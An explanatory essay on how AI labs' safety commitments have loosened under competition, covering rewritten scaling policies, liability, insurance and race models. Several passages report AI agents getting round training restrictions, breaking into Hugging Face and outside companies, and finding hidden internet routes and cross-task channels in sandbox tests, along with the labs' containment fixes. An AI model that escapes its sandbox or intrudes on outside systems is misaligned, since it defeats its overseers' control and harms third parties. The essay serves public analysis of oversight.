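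A lab may also loosen a safety limit because of what it has learned since setting it. The danger may be smaller than the lab feared, or a cheaper safeguard may work as well as halting development. A sensible firm would then revise the limit even if doing so saved no money. Outsiders have trouble telling such a revision from one made for convenience, because the company will say in both cases that it has learned something. One clue is whether the company ever makes its rules stricter, since honest learning should also reveal some dangers that are worse than expected.

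Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, detailed safeguards for the next few models but left those for models several generations away largely undefined. In its announcement of the third version, Anthropic (2026) says it had expected the later safeguards to be hard or impossible for one company to achieve, and had hoped governments would be helping by then. In May 2025 it kept its commitment on the nearer safeguards by activating the stricter protections it had planned against chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls a reasonable cost. In February 2026 it rewrote its commitments on the later safeguards before they applied.

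### What Anthropic rewrote

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The first version had committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

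The two lists differ most for AI that can greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a spy service or the company's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically and publish what it finds. A company could complete all of these substantial tasks and still be unable to make the argument.

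Anthropic sets this threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR estimated in October that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which suggests the threshold may not be far off, although METR used a later baseline period.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful one paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Slower laboratory studies finish after stronger models are available. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and a RAND report described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic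 could have defined the later safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited competitive pressure and a need for flexibility in an interview with Time.

A lab would be justified in breaking a promise to pause if pausing alone really did hand the lead to careless rivals. But Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its commitment before that justification applied. Every other lab can make the same argument, and each will probably consider itself more careful than its rivals.

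In exchange, the public gets more information about the risks. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and explain any gap between its own measures and its recommendations. In some circumstances, it must also let outside experts review the report. It has made further commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are following the same standard. However, it describes its goals for reducing the risks as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

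### Clauses about rivals

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) restricted the release or development of models according to their level of risk. The April 2025 revision added that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it.

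OpenAI attached conditions to this clause. It has to confirm rigorously that a rival has done what the clause describes, judge that loosening its limits wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI therefore can't loosen its limits merely because it expects a rival to be careless. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

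OpenAI also takes rivals into account in ordinary release decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. The company doesn't have to announce when it does this.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly allows the company to consider which models are already public when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, DeepMind reasons, the marginal risk from its own release "is likely low". The company may also accept a level of security for a model if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Neither provision requires DeepMind to announce that it relied on a rival's weak safeguards or to stay safer than the rival.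 DeepMind argues, much as Anthropic does, that some protections are worth much less to society unless every relevant developer adopts them.

DeepMind's revision also made the framework stricter in some ways. The company added warning levels below the ones that mark severe danger and raised its security standard against misuse. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the revision an improvement overall, but finds the governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

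### How small additions add up

A rule that looks only at added risk can let the total climb without limit. Suppose existing models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and each new release may add up to half a percentage point to the risk already present. Two firms take turns. The first release raises the total to 1.5%, the next to 2%, and after n releases the total is

R = 1% + n × 0.5%

After six releases, the total risk is 4%, even though no release broke the rule. After 18, it is 10%. Adding the risks slightly overstates the total, which would be 3.9% after six releases if the risks are independent. Each firm can truthfully say that its latest model added little risk, because each measures from the level its rival has just reached.

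A cap on total risk would stop the process. With a 2% cap, the firms could make only two of the six releases. But the next firm would have to stop because of risk that others had added, and it would probably call that unfair. OpenAI uses a different remedy in one part of its framework, where it judges whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Later models don't change that baseline, but they can still affect which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient.

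Judging a model by the risk it adds makes sense for some dangers. If a criminal can already get the same help from an unprotected model, another equally capable model may add almost nothing, and so may several more. But total risk rises when each model is a little more capable than the last, or when the model might itself cause the harm, since a rival's badly aligned model doesn't make anyone else's safer. DeepMind's framework reflects this difference by listing other companies' public models as a consideration for misuse but not for the dangers of automated AI research. OpenAI's clause on rivals, however, covers every category it tracks, including AI that improves itself.

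OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival should prevent a race to the bottom if firms measure their safeguards accurately. If two firms both keep such a promise, neither can fall below the other. But suppose both start at 80 out of 100 and each overrates its own safeguards by 5 points. The first believes it is at 85, so it cuts to a true 76, which it measures as 81. The second sees its rival at 76 and cuts to a true 72, which it measures as 77. After six cuts the firms are at 60 and 56, and each has believed throughout that it was the safer one. OpenAI's duty to announce a change and share evidence would help, because outsiders could dispute the measurement.

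### How practice drifts

Daily practice can change without anyone drafting or approving a new rule. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. People cross them when they spend so much that the firm fails, take on more work than they can keep up, or cut so many precautions that they have an accident. Managers push them away from the first boundary by asking for savings, and they move away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements bring them closer to the third boundary, usually without their being able to see where it is.

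Backup systems make that boundary harder to see. Suppose three teams check a lab's work, and each independently catches 90% of dangerous faults. One fault in 1,000 gets past all three. If the teams get busy and each catches only 70%, 27 in 1,000 get through. Each team knows only that it has become somewhat less thorough, and can reasonably assume the other two will catch what it misses.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the seals, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the seals still had enough safety margin, and kept flying. When damage appeared again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called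 this the normalisation of deviance. A departure from the design gradually became an expected result, and the engineers believed throughout that they were following proper procedure.

On the night before Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers reversed the advice. Seven astronauts died. The shuttle's 24 earlier flights were weak evidence of its safety, because even if one flight in 25 were fatal, there would be a 38% chance (0.96^24) of 24 safe flights in a row.

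The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in resemble this pattern in that OpenAI's staff twice kept testing after discovering that agents had got round their restrictions. But this lasted a few weeks, not years, and OpenAI did make repairs. There is also evidence against drift. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, whereas the shuttle engineers had treated doubtful evidence as permission to continue.

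Neither theory fully fits the rewritten frameworks. Drift happens unnoticed, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI published their new rules and explained them. The cost pressure Rasmussen describes may still have influenced the new rules, but Vaughan's account is mainly about people who no longer recognize deviations as such.

### What staff have described

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything near that share. If so, this closely matches the promise in the worked example. OpenAI gained goodwill when it announced the promise,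 but had to supply the chips later, when paying customers and product teams wanted them too.

OpenAI disputed Leike's charge that it had put products before safety, according to Voss. Altman agreed with Leike at the time that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it, but he didn't say in that reply whether its priorities had slipped.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. His posts reached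 more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

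If Marks is right, normalisation of deviance doesn't explain what happens at Anthropic well. The engineers Vaughan studied had come to see the damage as acceptable, but Anthropic's senior staff apparently don't see the danger that way. They continue because they expect others to, which is also how the company justified its new policy. Coxon's description of OpenAI fits Vaughan's account better, but it is one former employee's impression of his colleagues' state of mind.

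Executives at both companies respond to such criticism by denying that safety and capability inherently conflict. According to Nolan, they say more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, even though their failures can do more harm. This argument is about the models and doesn't address whether competition has changed the companies' rules. In explaining its rewrite, Anthropic comes close to conceding that it has.

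Resignations, like leaks to journalists, come mostly from people who are worried. Leike and Coxon also described priorities and motives rather than naming a particular limit their employer had broken. Their accounts are better evidence that pressure existed than of how it changed any specific rule.

### An outside scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares the companies from outside. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. These are the overall grades and two of the six areas:

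| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

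("Existential safety" covers a company's preparation for AI that people can no longer control.)

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. They called this "moving goalposts". One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the companies' documents. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards only if it judges that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and Anthropic declined to promise a pause but did not say it would release a system it knew to be unsafe.

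Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Anthropic received the best grade for its safety framework while the Future of Life Institute was urging it to reverse the February rewrite. Experts grade the whole framework against their idea of a good one, so a company can remove a major commitment and still get the best grade if its rivals promised less.

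Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies, including all three with failing grades, didn't answer the survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The index also measures published rules and reported conduct better than what happens inside a lab. Still, anyone can check the finding about pause pledges against the companies' own documents, and the wording of Anthropic's confirms it.

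### Whether rules tighten only after incidents

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades leave out the summer's break-ins and the labs' responses. On 18 August OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking.

The second reason tested one of OpenAI's own limits. Under the April 2025 framework, the company had to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it paused some training and began rewriting the framework. On 28 August, according to Nolan, it started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. This didn't necessarily break the rule,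 because OpenAI decides what the Critical standard is and when it has specified enough safeguards. But a company that can satisfy a limit by writing a new standard is much less constrained than the word "halt" suggests.

However, the new rules are stricter in practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the isolated environments in which it trains new ones. The attacking agents found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training.

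The rules OpenAI announced on 18 November go further and address what went wrong in July quite directly. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and the system automatically stops the job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

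The timing suggests that labs tighten their rules mainly after incidents, but there are exceptions. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, as its own policy required when its models approached a threshold. DeepMind raised its security standard in April 2026, before the summer's break-ins. OpenAI (2026) published an additional framework in May to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. Legislation and limits set in advance can therefore also make rules stricter. In August, OpenAI had an incident while also approaching a threshold, so its announcement can't show which mattered more.

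Unlike a forecast, an incident ends arguments about whether the danger is real. But a lab learns mostly about the kind of failure that just happened. The break-in led OpenAI to isolate its training systems but revealed nothing about whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Learning from incidents also works only if the world can recover from the first serious failure.

Rasmussen's model suggests that the new rules will come under the most pressure after a quiet period. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's added monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. On $100 million of computing, that is $20 million. Few managers would have proposed saving that money in August 2026, but someone probably will after two years without a break-in.

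## When profit favours caution

A finance director will find it harder to cut $20 million from monitoring if customers are paying for that monitoring. A careless company may lose buyers, fail to hire good people, end up in court or be unable to get insurance, and any of these can make caution cheaper.

Firms can profit from caution most easily when safety work improves the product. A model that follows instructions and indicates when its answers are uncertain is both safer and more useful, so the lab can recover the cost of developing those qualities. Other safety work protects people who never bought the product, or prevents a disaster that might happen once in fifty years. A bank gets no better service when its AI supplier prevents someone else from using the model to design a virus. Whether profit favours caution therefore depends on who can see a particular kind of safety, how they can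 reward it and how soon.

### What business customers pay for

A business that builds on a model usually hears about the model's mistakes within days or weeks. Tsoy gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency will therefore pay more for a model that causes fewer such accidents, so the lab that supplies it can earn money from safety even if the public never blames the lab.

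The lab doesn't collect the full value of its safety work, though. In Tsoy's model, it negotiates a fee with each agency and gets a share φ of what the model is worth to that agency. Its safety training is also less relevant to an agency's business than training on the agency's own data. The model treats n of the lab's training examples as equivalent to n^ρ of the agency's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. (If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the lab do as much good as 100 from the agency.) When agencies pay by subscription and also do some safety training themselves, the lab's safety training as a fraction of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit is

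φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the lab does a quarter of that amount. The agencies make up the difference with their own training, so their chatbots are just as safe but cost more to make safe. If the agencies do no training of their own, their customers can end up with less safe chatbots. The agencies would all gain by paying the lab to do more, but they don't, because each negotiates separately. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model.

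Buyers care about trust, but it is less clear that they pay for safety. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 senior executives at large companies. About 80% of the companies were comfortable getting models directly from the labs, up from about 40% in March 2024. Executives gave data security as one reason for preferring closed models, which only the developer can run or license. But Wang and colleagues, who write that "R&D is customer acquisition", attribute Anthropic's gains to its most advanced models, which 75% of its customers were using.

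The investment firm that published the survey owns a stake in OpenAI, the sample wasn't random, and the results don't include what anyone would pay for a safer model. The executives also seem to think of trust mostly in terms of their own data and the accuracy of the answers they get. 81% of the companies used or were testing three or more families of models, so they could easily move work to a more careful supplier, or to one whose safeguards refuse fewer requests.

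Customers' interests can conflict with the protection of outsiders. To catch hackers and fraudsters, a lab needs to look at how people use its models, but many businesses want "zero data retention", under which the lab keeps none of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise the company worked out with more than 100 customers. The data needed to detect misuse will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. This is a good example of commercial pressure leading to a better safeguard, since customers get privacy and outsiders keep some protection. Customers also benefit from the monitoring, because it can reveal that someone has stolen their passwords. But the system wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it in September. In the meantime, eligible customers would get zero data retention on two of Anthropic's strongest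 models, which presumably means that the company detects less misuse.

### Recruits and the race to the top

People who apply for jobs at AI labs often understand the technology better than customers do, and the labs compete hard for them. Amodei gives them a large role in what he calls the "Race to the Top". In his November 2026 essay, he argues that one careful company can make the whole industry safer by publishing safety methods that others adopt, by attracting talented people through responsible practices that rivals then have to match, and by sharing risk analyses that help the public oversee AI.

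His argument is most specific about recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he writes, and many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. After a few candidates do this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, recruits can change a rival's policy within a hiring season, much faster than a legislature or a court would.

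Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in this strategy. A careful company has more influence on its rivals if it leads the field, but its lead also makes the field move faster. Recruiting adds to the problem, because talented engineers who join a lab because it is careful also help it build more capable models.

Mowshowitz objects that by racing towards superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to race on both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks rivals who copied them would still be unsafe and would also be developing AI faster. He also points out that Amodei says the strategy still works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for leading. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but suspects that some candidates mention a safety practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic.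 If so, rivals would overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

In Gan's model of the race, the entry of a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. To leave the world no worse off, a careful newcomer would have to improve the industry's practices enough to cut the total hazard by nearly half. This estimate is rough and depends on all of Gan's assumptions. But a lab clearly can't meet such a standard through its own good behaviour alone, and would also have to change its rivals' behaviour a great deal.

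Karpf doubts that voluntary arrangements can do this. In his first essay, from September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply to join them. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause gives this prediction some support.

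The best reply is that legislators can more easily require practices that some companies have already adopted voluntarily. In November Amodei proposed federal legislation covering risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, and wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas. By then evaluators were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to a narrower version. This doesn't fully answer Karpf's complaint that Anthropic asks for rules it already follows, but a rule that favours one company can still be a good one, especially if the government enforces it.

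A harder worry to answer is that labs may copy each other's retreats as readily as their improvements. Four labs have weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and each retreat makes the next easier to defend. The evidence for the recruiting effect is also Amodei's own account, which nobody outside the company has checked. Outsiders could test whether recruits have the influence he describes if labs published candidates' reasons for turning them down and the dates when they changed the related policies.

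### Reputation after an incident

Bad publicity can reach customers and investors within hours, but only after someone discovers what happened. Evidence from 2026 suggests that customers forgive quickly, or that they don't much mind harm to other people. OpenAI's revenue kept growing after its models broke into Hugging Face, and when it stalled in the autumn, insiders blamed a disappointing model. Anthropic also admitted that its models had broken into outside companies during tests, and two months later it held a record share offering. Both companies may still have lost some customers, and might have grown faster without the incidents.

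OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the break-in, at some expense. It may have acted partly from fear of losing trust, as well as from fear of new laws and real concern about safety. Reputation can thus influence managers even if few customers leave.

Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Being more careful can even hurt a firm's reputation. For example, two labs might each have ten incidents in a year. One monitors its models closely, finds eight and reports them all, while the other barely looks and finds two. The first lab would seem four times as dangerous to a newspaper reader.

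### When a company can't pay for the harm

Legal liability lets people who aren't customers make a company pay for harming them. If a firm had to fully compensate everyone it harmed, it would count their losses as its own, and the externality would disappear. But a court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats the risk of a $100,000 liability exactly like the risk of a $30,000 one, because they would lose everything either way.

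A firm worth y spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm L. Society is best off when the firm minimises x + p(x)L. A firm that cares only about money minimises x + p(x)y instead, so if y is a tenth of L, it counts only a tenth of the benefit of each precaution. For example, a company worth $100 billion with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm expects to pay at most $1 billion, while society expects to lose $10 billion.

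Suppose a precaution would halve that chance. It is worth $5 billion to society, but its value to the company depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the company pays whenever it causes harm, so the precaution saves it $0.5 billion. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. If a court would accept the precaution as sufficient care, taking it saves the company the whole expected payment of $1 billion.

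| Cost of the precaution | Best for society | Company under strict liability | Company under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | Take it | Takes it | Takes it |
| $0.8 billion | Take it | Skips it | Takes it |
| $2 billion | Take it | Skips it | Skips it |

A negligence rule therefore gives a company that can't pay in full a stronger reason to be careful, as Shavell also found. Amodei favours this kind of rule for AI. He writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that companies should be responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect them from being sued, and that liability alone isn't enough.

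But negligence liability does little to discourage a company from starting a dangerous project. A company that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it may go ahead with a project whose remaining risk outweighs its benefits. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. For a frontier lab, the equivalent decision would be whether to train the next model at all.

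The largest labs are now worth more than the company in the table. Anthropic is valued at $1.75 trillion, so its owners could in principle lose more than the $1 trillion of harm. But much of that value depends on expected growth and would shrink in a disaster, just as victims tried to claim it. The company's cash would cover only about an eighth of the harm. Shavell (2005) discusses one remedy, a minimum asset requirement, which bars people from an activity unless they own enough to pay for some of the harm they might do. A requirement high enough to cover a catastrophe would exclude almost every AI company except the largest.

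### Proving fault

Even a rich company pays damages only if victims show that its AI system contributed to the harm and, under a negligence rule, that the company was careless. This is hard to prove because the company holds most of the records, courts have had little time to decide what reasonable care means for a frontier lab, and another person's choices often come between the model's answer and the injury. If victims of the disaster in the example could prove fault only one time in five, the company's expected payment under negligence would fall from $1 billion to $0.2 billion, and it would skip even the $0.4 billion precaution.

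OpenAI has made such a defence in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman suing the company says ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

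Eight state attorneys general made a different argument against OpenAI in separate but coordinated suits filed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, especially for children. They also allege that the company rushed from one release to the next with too little testing, and they cite the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

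Private suits have accumulated too. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated cases on 1 December. In several, families say ChatGPT contributed to a relative's death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes the families as still finding out whether they can hold the company legally responsible. All these claims remain allegations, and the eight state suits were less than two months old at the start of December.

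The states' complaints include OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to give more of its computing power to safety research. Breaking such a promise once cost a company little but may now become expensive, which would discourage companies from weakening their commitments over time. But cautious lawyers might advise companies to promise less. The private cases about deaths rely on records of what a model told a particular person. A lab that contributed to a catastrophe through years of hurried research would not leave such simple evidence. Labs can also release several new models before a court decides a case about an old one.

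### Insurers that decline the risk

Insurers have a reason to inspect the firms they cover and charge careless ones more, because they would have to pay for an accident. Shavell showed that if insurers can observe how careful a firm is and set the premium accordingly, a fully insured firm takes the right amount of care. If they can't, insurance may make the firm less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers, but it would struggle to judge whether a lab has looked hard enough for deception in a new model.

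Firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause also have little reason to buy full insurance. Insuring the whole $1 trillion in the example would cost at least $10 billion, of which $9 billion would pay for losses the company would never bear. The company might buy a smaller policy or none.

Insurers are meanwhile preparing to exclude many AI risks from ordinary business policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusion clauses for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as libel. The clauses have been available since January 2026, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026), and brokers are urging businesses to check what their policies still cover. In August, *The AI clause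 that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force. No state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover.

A lawyer Jergler interviewed said that insurers were still deciding how widely to use the clauses, and that this might not be clear until customers renewed their policies. Some in the business want narrower exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad ones could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

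These clauses mainly affect companies that use AI, and they could make those companies more careful. A contractor who has to pay for an AI system's mistakes will check its work or look for a safer supplier. But an exclusion also removes the insurer, which might have compared thousands of accidents and worked out which precautions prevent them.

### What happened with seat belts

Seat belts are a useful test of how willing buyers are to pay for safety, because belts mainly protect the person who buys them. Ford offered them as an optional extra in 1956 and advertised safety heavily, but most buyers did without them. The figure in popular accounts, that only 2% of Ford buyers paid the $27, is doubtful because it circulates without supporting sales records.

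Car buyers who refused to pay $27 for a seat belt were turning down a bargain. Suppose a driver's chance of dying in a crash was 1 in 5,000 a year and a belt cut it by 45%, the US government's usual estimate for people in the front seats of cars. Over ten years, the belt would lower the chance of death by 9 in 10,000. A buyer who understood this and still refused was valuing their life at less than $30,000. More probably, buyers never did the calculation, disliked wearing a belt or assumed they wouldn't crash. If people won't pay $27 to protect themselves from a rare danger, a lab can't expect its customers to pay much to protect strangers from an even rarer one.

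Federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968, so buyers no longer had to choose them. But government surveys in the early 1980s found that only about one driver in seven wore one. In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear belts, and nearly every other state followed. About nine in ten people in front seats now wear one. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that greater use of belts reduced deaths, but by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant support for the theory that people who wear belts drive more carelessly.

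Carmakers now advertise safety and many buyers look for it, partly because buyers can compare cars. The US government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s and turned them into star ratings in the 1990s. AI buyers would benefit from something similar, but an AI model, unlike a car, may recognise that someone is testing it. Carmakers can also learn from thousands of real crashes every year, while collecting that kind of data on AI would require many catastrophes to happen.

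Crash ratings at first mostly measured how well a car protected the people inside it. A heavy car can do well on that measure and still be more dangerous to anyone it hits. Pedestrians have no say in which cars other people buy, and in Europe their protection came through the law, which since 2005 has required new car models to pass tests of how badly they would injure a person on foot.

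## When companies slow down, alone or together

Europe's pedestrian tests applied to every carmaker, so no company lost sales by being the only one to comply. An AI lab that slows down alone lacks that protection. It may still be willing to slow down if it expects its rivals to do the same, and economists have begun to work out when that expectation is reasonable. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in the second half of 2026, which provides some evidence of what happens in practice.

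### Two firms and a safety threshold

In most of the race models described earlier, labs choose a speed once and never react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like. Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and a firm that races for a year gains one unit of capability. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that neither firm can change.

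The firms are safe as long as the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and that risk stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further from the threshold. During a pause, the risk continues until safety catches up, because the existing models are still above the threshold.

Until there is a disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

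e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. In a year of racing, a firm's own progress raises its profit by about α and its rival's progress lowers it by about β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

### When slowing down pays for both

Take two firms that are level and exactly at the threshold. They can both pace, moving at speed g so that they stay safe for good, or they can both race. Assume for now that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, and let r be the rate at which the firms discount future profits. Measured in years of current profit, the two options are worth

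pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing = 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Racing makes profits grow faster, at α − β instead of g(α − β), but it also exposes the firms to a yearly hazard λ of losing everything. Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger than racing's. The discount rate cancels out, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04 a year, profits grow 4% a year under racing and 2% under pacing, so pacing is worthwhile when the hazard is at least 2% a year. With a discount rate of 10% and a hazard of 3%, pacing is worth 12.5 years of current profit and racing is worth 11.1. If the hazard is 1%, racing is worth 14.3 years of current profit.

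When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard." This is the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as under the rising hazard.

AI labs' sales have been growing far faster than 4% a year. If joint racing raised profits by 20% a year, and the firms discounted the future at an even higher rate, pacing would benefit them only if the hazard reached at least 10%. Firms in a booming market therefore have to believe the danger is much larger before they gain from slowing down. Faster safety research lowers the hazard needed. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves it, because the firms can then stay safe while moving faster.

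### Why one firm may race anyway

Two firms can both prefer a slower pace and still race each other. If they are level and only one slows down, the other sets the frontier, and the slower firm loses growth without making anyone safer. Slowing down alone helps only a firm that is ahead, and only until its rival catches up.

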